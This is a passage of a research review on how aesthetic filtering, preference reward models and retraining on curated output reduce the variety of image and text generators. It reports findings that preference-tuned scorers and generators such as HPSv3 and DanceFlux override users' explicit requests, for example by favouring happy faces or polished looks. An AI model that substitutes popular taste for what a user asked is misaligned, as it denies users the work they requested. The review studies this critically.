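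The developers of Stable Diffusion used the lower thresholds. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, they trained version 1.1 without an aesthetic filter, then trained it further on images that scored above 5 to produce version 1.2. They produced version 1.4 by training version 1.2 further with the same filter, so over 60% of version 1.4's training steps used filtered images. For version 2, they started from scratch with a threshold of 4.5, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. Researchers often use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune existing generators.

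Before scoring images for aesthetics, LAION had used CLIP to check whether each caption matched its picture, which cut about 50 billion pairs from the web to the 5.86 billion in LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited the same kind of filter on a similar dataset and found that it was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people and to non-Western regions. Some imbalances in the final collection therefore probably predate the aesthetic scores.

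### Whose ratings the predictor learned from

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the predictor's history from code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video found through LAION's Discord server. The ratings came from three sources.

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | Members of the photography contest site dpchallenge.com | 210 |
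| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The contest members supplied almost all the ratings but only 60% of the images. If each image counted once in training, however many people rated it, one rating by a SAC volunteer carried about 175 times the weight of one contest vote. The 50 most active SAC volunteers gave 87% of that dataset's ratings, so a few dozen people may have determined the scores for more than a quarter of the training images.

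These groups also had particular tastes. The contest photographs date from 2002 to 2012 and come from an English-language site. According to SAC's documentation, its raters were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts, whose preferences would lean towards fantasy and science. Their ratings of early AI-generated pictures helped decide which human-made images would train later generators.

Contest votes also differ from the other ratings because members judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs in contests on unpleasant themes like fear tended to get lower scores, so a predictor that treats those scores as absolute may score a frightening picture lower because of its subject.

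Schuhmann made the final design choices by eye. He tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but chose the simple formula because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest. He also said that including each dataset once worked best for his "subjective taste". This was a reasonable way to build a quick prototype, and he asked for volunteers to improve it. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky called the training data "limited" and announced that a volunteer network would collect more ratings. But as of January 2026, Taylor and colleagues write, LAION had not released a new predictor to replace the 2022 version.

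### What the predictor scores highly

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art to find out what this standard favours. Only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows the results for some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
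| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

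Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177 highest-scoring works. The rest were mostly Western paintings and photographs. The researchers conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste.

The museum results can't fully separate culture from medium, though. European sculpture and decorative arts scored almost the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and both departments contain many objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may give higher scores to painted scenes than to photographs of objects such as vases. A better test would compare similar works from different cultures, such as Persian and French paintings of people.

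WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, makes it easier to compare paintings with other paintings. The researchers scored 81,444 of its works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

| Group | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
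| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 0.1% |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 97% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 0.1% |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0% |

Cortès and Antoine Blanchard both painted city scenes, and 168 of Blanchard's 170 works scored above 6.5. These two painters may explain why cityscapes scored so well. If all their works count as cityscapes, only about 3.9% of the other cityscapes reached 6.5, which is close to the share for landscapes.

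Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor measures photorealism more than aesthetic quality. That seems too narrow, since Impressionist paintings and Japanese woodblock prints also scored well. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compared several predictors on a small set of pictures and found that LAION's gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots, while two others gave especially high scores to black-and-white photography. LAION's top-scoring pictures may be alike more in showing a recognisable scene or person than in having a realistic style.

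The audit mostly compares images above and below 6.5, a much stricter threshold than the ones used for Stable Diffusion. Picasso's and Warhol's median scores are both above 5, so more than half of their works in the sample would have passed the filter for version 1. Just under half of the abstract paintings would have passed it. More than half of the museum's Greek and Roman images would have failed even version 2's threshold of 4.5. Filtering Stable Diffusion's training images would therefore have removed many abstract works and museum objects, but not all of them.

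Taylor and colleagues also compared the captions of LAION's 6.5 subset with those of all 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word appears with high-scoring images and how often it would appear with them by chance. A value of 0 means no association, and a negative value means the filter tends to exclude images whose captions contain the word.

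Of the identity terms tested, words for women had the highest value, appearing in 15,706 captions in the 6.5 subset. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common there than expected by chance, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common. Some of the counts are very small, with 20 captions containing "lesbian" or its plural and none containing "non-binary".

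These figures describe captions, which often leave out who is in the picture. They may also reflect where the pictures came from. About 52% of the 6.5 subset came from 25 websites, including some where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. If pictures on those sites are more often captioned "portrait of a woman", pictures with that caption could score higher because of the sites' style.

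### What an average leaves out

The contest data included every vote, so it showed which photographs people disagreed about. Murray and co-workers, who compiled the data, found that the photographs with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional, for example because they used a photographic technique innovatively. The predictor learned only from each photograph's average vote, which hides that disagreement.

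This doesn't mean that unconventional pictures always get low scores, since a divisive photograph can still have a high average. But a strict threshold makes it hard for minority tastes to survive. Suppose a picture's fans rate it 9 and everyone else rates it 3. If a share q of the raters are fans, the average is

3(1 − q) + 9q = 3 + 6q.

The picture passes a threshold of 5 if at least a third of the raters are fans. To pass 6.5, it needs about 58%, so a picture that only a minority loves can't pass. A picture that everyone mildly likes and rates 7 passes both thresholds.

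A different rule could keep any picture that at least a quarter of raters score 8 or higher. This rule would work with the contest data but not with SAC and LAION-Logos, because more than half of their images have only one rating. For those images, one volunteer's opinion stands in for everyone's. Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing general quality scores with descriptions of specific properties, such as photorealism, so that developers have to say which properties they want.

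### Did filtering change the generated images?

A filter that favours certain pictures probably makes a generator produce more pictures like them, but the audit doesn't measure how many more. Stable Diffusion's versions allow a rough comparison, because version 1.1 was trained without the aesthetic filter and later ones were trained with it.

In *GRADE* (2024), Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much the images from 12 generators varied. They prompted each generator for things such as a cookie without specifying details such as its shape, then used GPT-4o to identify those details in 60,000 images per generator. Each detail's diversity score is its Shannon entropy, the measure used in Spotify's podcast experiment, divided by its maximum possible value. The score is 0 if every cookie is round and 1 if all the possible shapes are equally common. The average score across many objects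 and details, calculated for one prompt at a time, was 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1, 0.53 for 1.4 and 0.51 for 2.1, but only 0.34 for the later Stable Diffusion 3.

The small gap between versions 1.1 and 1.4 suggests that filtering at a threshold of 5 did little to this kind of variety. But the versions also differ in how long they trained, and the measure covers details such as shape and colour but not artistic style. A generator could therefore stop producing abstract paintings without scoring lower. Rassin and colleagues link low diversity to larger models and to training captions that leave out details such as shape and colour. Stricter filtering could also have contributed to the later decline.

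A controlled experiment at Amazon comes closer to isolating the effect. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained one model on a billion unfiltered web images and another of the same design on a filtered set of 250 million. The filtered images had an average LAION aesthetic score of 5.33, compared with 5.00 for the unfiltered ones. Images generated by the model trained on the filtered set averaged 5.20, compared with 5.07 for the other model, so about 40% of the difference in the training data carried over to the output. Both models followed prompts about equally well.

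This is the most direct evidence that filtering shifts generated images towards what a scorer rates highly, but the filter also removed duplicates, small pictures and sexual content. The researchers measured the shift with LAION's own predictor, so the higher scores don't show that people liked the images more. They also didn't measure how varied the images were. The number of different nouns in the captions fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million, but a dataset a quarter of the size would contain fewer anyway. The model trained on unfiltered data also produced more meme text, which many users wouldn't want.

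People do seem to like the results of some filters. *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023) found that viewers preferred videos from a model trained on curated clips. The advantage held when the curated and uncurated sets each had 50 million examples, so it wasn't due to the amount of data.

Other filters have made generators worse. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes training two copies of a small generator, one on about 1.18 billion images and the other on the 43% that passed extra checks. The checks covered size, brightness, colour saturation, watermarks and a "natural score", but not LAION's aesthetic score. The extra filtering lowered the score on a test of writing legible text inside pictures from 0.52 to 0.12. Scores also fell on two broader tests and barely changed on a third. The filter may have removed many of the posters and diagrams from which a generator can learn to write.

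The damage can also depend on how strict the filter is. *Alchemist* (2025) describes an attempt to improve Stable Diffusion models with pictures that other aesthetic and technical-quality predictors selected. Overly strict thresholds skewed the dataset's content, and the resulting models followed prompts less well.

In *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), Daras, Klivans and colleagues write that filtering out poor images usually gives better results than treating all images alike, but reduces diversity. Their method keeps the poor images and uses them for only part of the training. Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from pictures. Under heavy noise, a blurred photograph looks almost the same as a sharp one, so the model can still learn overall composition from it. The model learns fine detail mainly from the good images. The researchers report gains in both quality and diversity. However,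 their method is designed for blur and similar flaws, not for sharp photographs of unpopular subjects.

None of these experiments changed only the LAION score. For a cleaner test, researchers could train two generators on equally large samples from the same collection, one selected at random and the other by predictor score. They could then compare the range of styles in the output, using a measure other than the predictor. They would have to do this before any tuning, because developers often also train generators to raise their scores from a scoring model.

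The effect of aesthetic filtering on current generators is even harder to judge. According to Taylor and colleagues, Stability AI's 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Developers who do describe their methods have made different choices. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a process that still uses an aesthetic scoring model to remove unattractive pictures but is meant to preserve a variety of styles. The MOSS-Image team dropped its extra filter and instead used training captions that mention flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces, so that the generator could learn from a flawed picture without treating its flaws as normal.

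## Generators trained to please a scoring model

Developers can also use a scorer after a generator's initial training on images or texts. In preference tuning, the generator produces new works, a reward model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring works. The generator is the maker in this part of the feedback loop, so the evidence covers how scores change what makers produce, but not audiences' taste.

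### From people's choices to a score

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe how they built Human Preference Score v3, a widely used image scorer. Annotators saw two pictures for the same prompt and chose the better one. A model that handles both images and text processes each picture together with the prompt, and a small added network turns the result into a score. The standard reward-model formula converts the gap between two pictures' scores into a predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, about 73% for a one-point lead.

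Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is

−ln(the predicted chance of the choice the person made).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen picture scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training corrects wrong predictions more strongly than it reinforces right ones. HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is, which makes its predictions less extreme for pairs that are hard to judge.

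When people disagree about which of two pictures is better, a reward model can learn how divided they are. If 60% choose picture 1, the loss is lowest when its score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than picture 2's. But the scores don't indicate whether the same 40% of people prefer the less popular style every time.

### The disagreement HPSv3 never saw

To get reliable labels, Ma and colleagues first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. Would-be annotators then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main collection, and the researchers trained HPSv3 only on pairs where the confidence level for the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%.

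Filtering out comparisons that divide annotators makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but in art it can also come from differences in taste. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the filter discards the cases where unconventional preferences would appear. Suppose annotators almost always prefer a sharp picture to a blurred one but split 60 to 40 over a deliberately blurred photograph. The filter removes the second comparison, so the model may apply what it learned from the first and give the photograph a much lower score.

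Some contested choices stayed in the data, because Ma and colleagues also collected 331,955 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and used each user's own selection as the label. But to find good photographs for another part of the data, they kept only the 10% in each category that an earlier aesthetic predictor rated highest.

### Why maximizing an average preference narrows output

To tune a generator, developers use the reward model to score several works that the generator produces for each prompt. They then adjust the generator to make the better-scoring works more likely, and repeat the process many times. If nothing else constrained the training, the best-scoring generator would be one that always produced its single highest-scoring work.

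Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the base model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a model that learns too much from one reward gets worse at other things. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of producing work y and π(y) is the tuned model's, training tries to maximize

average score − β · Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they separate. The constant β sets how much drifting costs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the distribution that maximizes this objective,

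π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose a base model draws half its portraits as sketches and half as glossy paintings, and 60% of people prefer the paintings. The reward model scores paintings 0.41 points higher. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model, is 1, the ideal tuned model makes 60% paintings, which matches people's preferences. With β at 0.5 it makes 69%, and with β at 0.1 it makes 98%. The 40% of people who prefer sketches then get one only 2% of the time, even though the reward model reflects the 60/40 split accurately.

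The narrowing can be far more extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they call a common setting, a score 0.1 points higher makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning. Real training usually stops well short of this extreme, but the calculation shows that better optimization wouldn't fix the problem, because the objective itself favours a narrow result.

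If two works have the same score, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a style that was rare in the base model stays rare even if it scores as well as common styles.

### How much variety image generators lose

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this narrowing in Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The researchers used several training methods to raise Flux's score from HPSv2.1, the predecessor of HPSv3. They then gave each version 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of face, artistic style, layout or lighting. The table shows results for two of the methods.

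| Version of Flux | HPSv2.1 score | Coverage of artistic styles | Photographic variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 |

The version with the highest score lost about three-quarters of its style coverage. Its result on a separate test of following instructions also fell, from 0.66 to 0.52. Both tuned versions sometimes gave people nearly identical faces when the prompts asked for different ones, and produced their usual look when the prompts asked for black-and-white pictures.

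These prompts explicitly asked for variety, so the loss isn't just a change in the generator's default output. Results from other scoring models were mixed. The average score from an aesthetic predictor fell from 6.4 to 5.9, but the Flow-GRPO version scored slightly higher than the original on two others.

### When the request is for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues tested whether scorers and generators follow a request that conflicts with popular taste. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions, adding to each a request for two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. Each generator made one picture from each original caption and another from the rewritten version.

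The researchers then gave several scorers both pictures and the unconventional request. A scorer that took the request into account would score the picture that fitted it higher. A large language model that can read images judged which picture fitted the request, and its judgments agreed closely with people's (kappa of 0.80). The researchers left out ties.

| Scorer | How often it picked the picture that fitted the request |
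|---|---|
| BLIP-L (not tuned on preferences) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (not tuned on preferences) | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L estimate only how well a picture matches a text. Their success suggests that the requests weren't too complicated for a scorer to interpret. HPSv3 did worse than guessing because it often scored the more attractive picture above the one the user had asked for.

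PickScore and the original HPS were right about as often as GPT-5 Chat, so the results aren't evidence against all preference scorers. But HPS got worse at this task with each version tested. Its developers may have made it better at predicting popular choices and, in doing so, worse at detecting when a user wanted something else.

### Sad faces, grainy photographs and real paintings

The first test varied several qualities at once, so Guo and colleagues also isolated emotion. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then tested whether each scorer picked the happy or the unhappy version when the prompt described the negative emotion.

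| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 chose the happy face more often than the requested emotion in all three cases. DanceFlux, a version of the image generator Flux tuned on HPSv2.1 and on how well pictures match their prompts, showed a similar bias. With BLIP as the judge, it scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while the version of Flux it started from scored about 0.5 for both.

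For photographs, the researchers used the contest pictures that had supplied most of the LAION predictor's ratings. With the help of language models, they selected 2,928 that seemed to use effects such as blur or grain deliberately. Another generator then made a clean picture of each photograph's subject. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, although the prompt specified the effect that only the photograph had. This is a large gap, since most HPSv3 scores fall between 0 and 15. For photographs that imitated damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

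This comparison also sets photographs from 2002 to 2012 beside images from a modern generator, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for the polished look of AI images. The editing test is better evidence of bias against a particular quality, because the same generator made both pictures.

About 10,000 real paintings had an average score of 5.86 from the scoring model HPSv3, which would have put them tenth of twelve on its August 2025 ranking of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI images can score 10 to 15. The image-text model BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content wasn't hard for a scorer to recognise. The scores show that HPSv3 is a poor guide to the quality of paintings. However, the generators had worked from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that they make better art.

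### Generators that followed the request

Preference tuning doesn't always make a generator ignore unusual requests. Guo and colleagues measured this using HPSv3's bias. They scored each generator's two pictures against the ordinary caption and calculated how much lower the picture made from the unconventional request scored. A large drop suggests that the generator did abandon its usual look.

| Generator | What its developers tuned it for | Fall in HPSv3 score |
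|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably general appeal | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and matching the prompt | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex instructions | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next version | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | General appeal | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Unpublished | 9.4 |

DanceFlux changed its pictures least, and about 64% of the time its unconventional picture fitted the request no better than its ordinary one. The version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore also changed its pictures less than the original model did, but it didn't fail significantly more often.

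Flux Krea did best among the versions of Flux, even though its developers had tuned it on preferences. They chose pictures to suit their own taste, and have argued that averaging everyone's preferences gives a result that satisfies nobody. But they also started from a raw, less tuned version of Flux, so their taste may not explain the whole difference.

Google's Nano Banana followed the requests even better, and it also makes conventionally attractive pictures. A generator can therefore learn a popular style without losing the ability to depart from it. Google hasn't published its training methods, so how it achieved this is unclear.

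### Is pleasing most people a reasonable default?

A developer could reply that most users want attractive pictures, and that blur and bad lighting are usually mistakes. Guo and colleagues answer that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity might count as a technical flaw, and that even blur can convey motion or emotion. They also argue that a system pushes people towards majority taste when it keeps "correcting" their requests. They call this reversed alignment and relate it to value capture, in which a simple number replaces a richer goal.

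The developer's argument is good when the request is vague. Someone who asks for "a dog in a park" has given no sign of wanting a grainy photograph with the dog half out of the frame. The argument is much weaker when the user has explicitly asked for that kind of picture, as in these tests. Nano Banana's results also suggest that developers don't have to choose between the two groups of users. Reversed alignment remains a hypothesis, because the researchers measured pictures and scores but not whether users' taste changed.

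### Similar answers from different language models

Language models also go through preference tuning, and many of them give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 25 models to 100 such requests, with 50 answers per request from each model. Each answer was turned into an embedding, and similarity was measured on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82.

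Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat similar. Jiang and colleagues had used only answers to unrelated requests as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison.

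They also confirmed that the river is very common, finding it in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set the original team shared with them. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither team asked people to write metaphors under the same conditions, so we don't know how much more varied human answers would be.

### Scorers where readers disagree

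Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models and language-model judges score open-ended answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. The models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed strongly about an answer, or when the answers were of similar quality.

Part of this drop is probably statistical. If the answers in a group have similar average ratings, even a good scorer has little variation to predict, so correlations fall. Strong disagreement among raters also makes an average of 25 ratings less precise. The result still matters for tuning, because a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, and training then amplifies those differences.

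### Raters' preference for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that human raters systematically favour familiar text. From a public dataset, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had given equal marks for correctness. They used an untuned language model to estimate how typical each answer was, based on how easily the model could predict its words. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

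The researchers express this as

r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y),

where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Because γ is greater than 1, tuning favours whatever the base model said most often, even among answers of equal quality. Suppose a base model has two equally good jokes and tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6, and the tuned model tells the first joke 92% of the time.

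This example is only illustrative, since the researchers estimated α from average predictability per word, on a different scale. The ratings were also of an assistant's answers, not fiction. Typical answers may have been clearer as well as more familiar, and matching pairs on correctness wouldn't remove that difference. But the finding fits the evidence that Llama gave higher originality scores to stories it could predict more easily.

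A larger dataset wouldn't necessarily help. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that even a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' bias, because the bias is in the choices it learns from.

### Variety can disappear before preference tuning

Models usually go through supervised fine-tuning before any preference tuning. They learn to imitate example answers at this stage, which can also make their text repetitive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One line of the model learned mainly from the answers of two other models and lost 62% of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, averaged over 15 tasks. Preference tuning removed only another 4%.

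A second line, which learned from a broader mix of examples, lost 38% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in preference tuning. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety, so preserving variety at one stage does little good if the next stage removes it.

In 16 attempts, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while the finished models produced about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, but language-model judges can favour polished prose even when it is nonsense, so this preference may overstate how much readers would gain. The finished models also used a wider vocabulary while telling more similar stories, so counting different words would not have shown the loss of variety.

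The training examples themselves can supply a stock plot. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Not every model becomes repetitive, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's output can be more varied than the writing it is meant to match.

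### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, which asks a model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. They compared it with simply asking for five answers. People rated how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
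|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Almost all the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, while for stories the list alone barely helped and most of the improvement came from also asking for probabilities. Both methods somewhat lowered quality as rated by a language model, though the drop was smaller for larger models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all the answers in one list, and sometimes did worse. Its tests included short questions with many possible answers, which may resemble the joke task more than the story task.

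Other changes made when a model is used have done less to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts how freely a model chooses unlikely words, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Karouzos and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered and found that variety mostly stayed the same, while accuracy fell on harder tasks.

Developers can also correct the scorer before they tune a generator. Chen and colleagues found that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for overly glossy pictures. Their method, D²-Align, learns a more general adjustment to the scorer's representation of the prompt while the generator stays fixed, then tunes the generator on the adjusted score. In a test of variety, style coverage rose from 0.179 before tuning to 0.253, but fell to 0.044 with Flow-GRPO. The HPSv2.1 score still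 rose, from 0.310 to 0.343, and people preferred the pictures to those from the other methods. The team designed both the method and the test of variety, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

Another approach changes the training reward. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and adjust the scores above it so that the ideal model produces all good answers equally often. Good answers that the base model rarely produces get a larger bonus. The researchers report better quality and more variety in both language models and models that propose chemical compounds. The method still needs a scorer that places good unusual work above the threshold. If HPSv3 wrongly scores a picture below it, that picture gets no bonus.

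*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Ideally, a model would then produce two works with rewards of 6 and 4 in that proportion, instead of always producing the first. Developers would no longer need a drift penalty to prevent collapse, although they could still use one to preserve the base model's other abilities.

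Changes in training would help people who ask for only one answer, whereas verbalized sampling requires someone to request several and choose among them. An app could do both steps automatically, but if it used a reward model to choose, it could bring back the preference for typical work that requesting several answers was meant to avoid.

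## Models retrained on their own highest-rated output

People who use a generator often choose among its outputs, and the ones they keep can become training data for later generators. Midjourney, for example, shows users four pictures for each prompt, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users asked to enlarge. Users are only picking favourites, but repeatedly retraining on those picks has much the same effect as tuning on a score. Researchers have used mathematics and small experiments to study how selected works change the next generator. Most of this research assumes that the selectors' taste never changes, and none of it followed a commercial generator from version to version.

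### Why the average score rises and variety falls

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simple loop. A generator produces K candidates, a selector picks one, and developers train the next generator on many such picks. If candidate k has a score of r_k, the chance that the selector picks it is

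e^(r_k) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K)),

which extends the standard reward-model formula from two options to K. When K is very large, each work's probability in the next generator is its current probability multiplied by e^r and divided by the average of e^r over the current output. Works with an above-average e^r become more common, and the rest become rarer.

Suppose a generator produces two styles equally often, and one scores 0.41 points higher, so that 60% of people would prefer it in a direct comparison. Each round of retraining multiplies the favoured style's odds by 1.5. Its share rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten, although 40% of people still prefer the other style. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds are equivalent to one tuning run with a drift penalty β of 1/t, so ten rounds narrow the output as much as tuning with β at 0.1.

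The loop works more slowly when selectors see fewer candidates, because choosing one of K candidates can make a work at most K times as common in one round. With two candidates, the favoured style reaches 55% after one round and 89% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r).

Selection can raise the average only if some works score higher than others, and it gradually removes those differences. The average cannot exceed the highest possible value, so the gains must add up to a finite total, and the variance must therefore shrink to zero. In the two-style example, if e^r is 1.5 for the favoured style and 1 for the other, the average rises by 0.05 in the first round but by less than 0.003 in the eleventh, because little of the other style is left.

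When the variance in scores is zero, all the remaining works have the same score, but they can still differ in other ways. As in tuning, works with equal scores keep their original proportions relative to one another. If every glossy portrait got the same top score, the final generator would still produce every kind of glossy portrait. But scores are usually finely graded, so few works tie.

The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs. In each round, a generator made 50,000 pictures, a simulated selector kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. When the selector used a classifier's estimate of how likely each picture was to show an aeroplane as its score, the output collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds.

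In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever class it had chosen. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An aesthetic predictor could likewise make a subject rarer by scoring it slightly lower on average.

### What fresh human work changes

If human work makes up a share α of every training set, a style's share in the next generator is

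α × (its share of the human work) + (1 − α) × (its share of the selected output).

A style can therefore never fall below α times its share of the human work. If half of each training set in the example is fresh human work, split evenly between the two styles, the unpopular style can't fall below 25%, and it settles near 41%. The table shows the result for other amounts of human work.

| Fresh human work in each training set | Final share of the favoured style |
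|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 53% |

A little human-made work in the training data is enough to stop the unpopular style from disappearing, but it takes a lot of human-made work to keep the mix of styles close to what people make.

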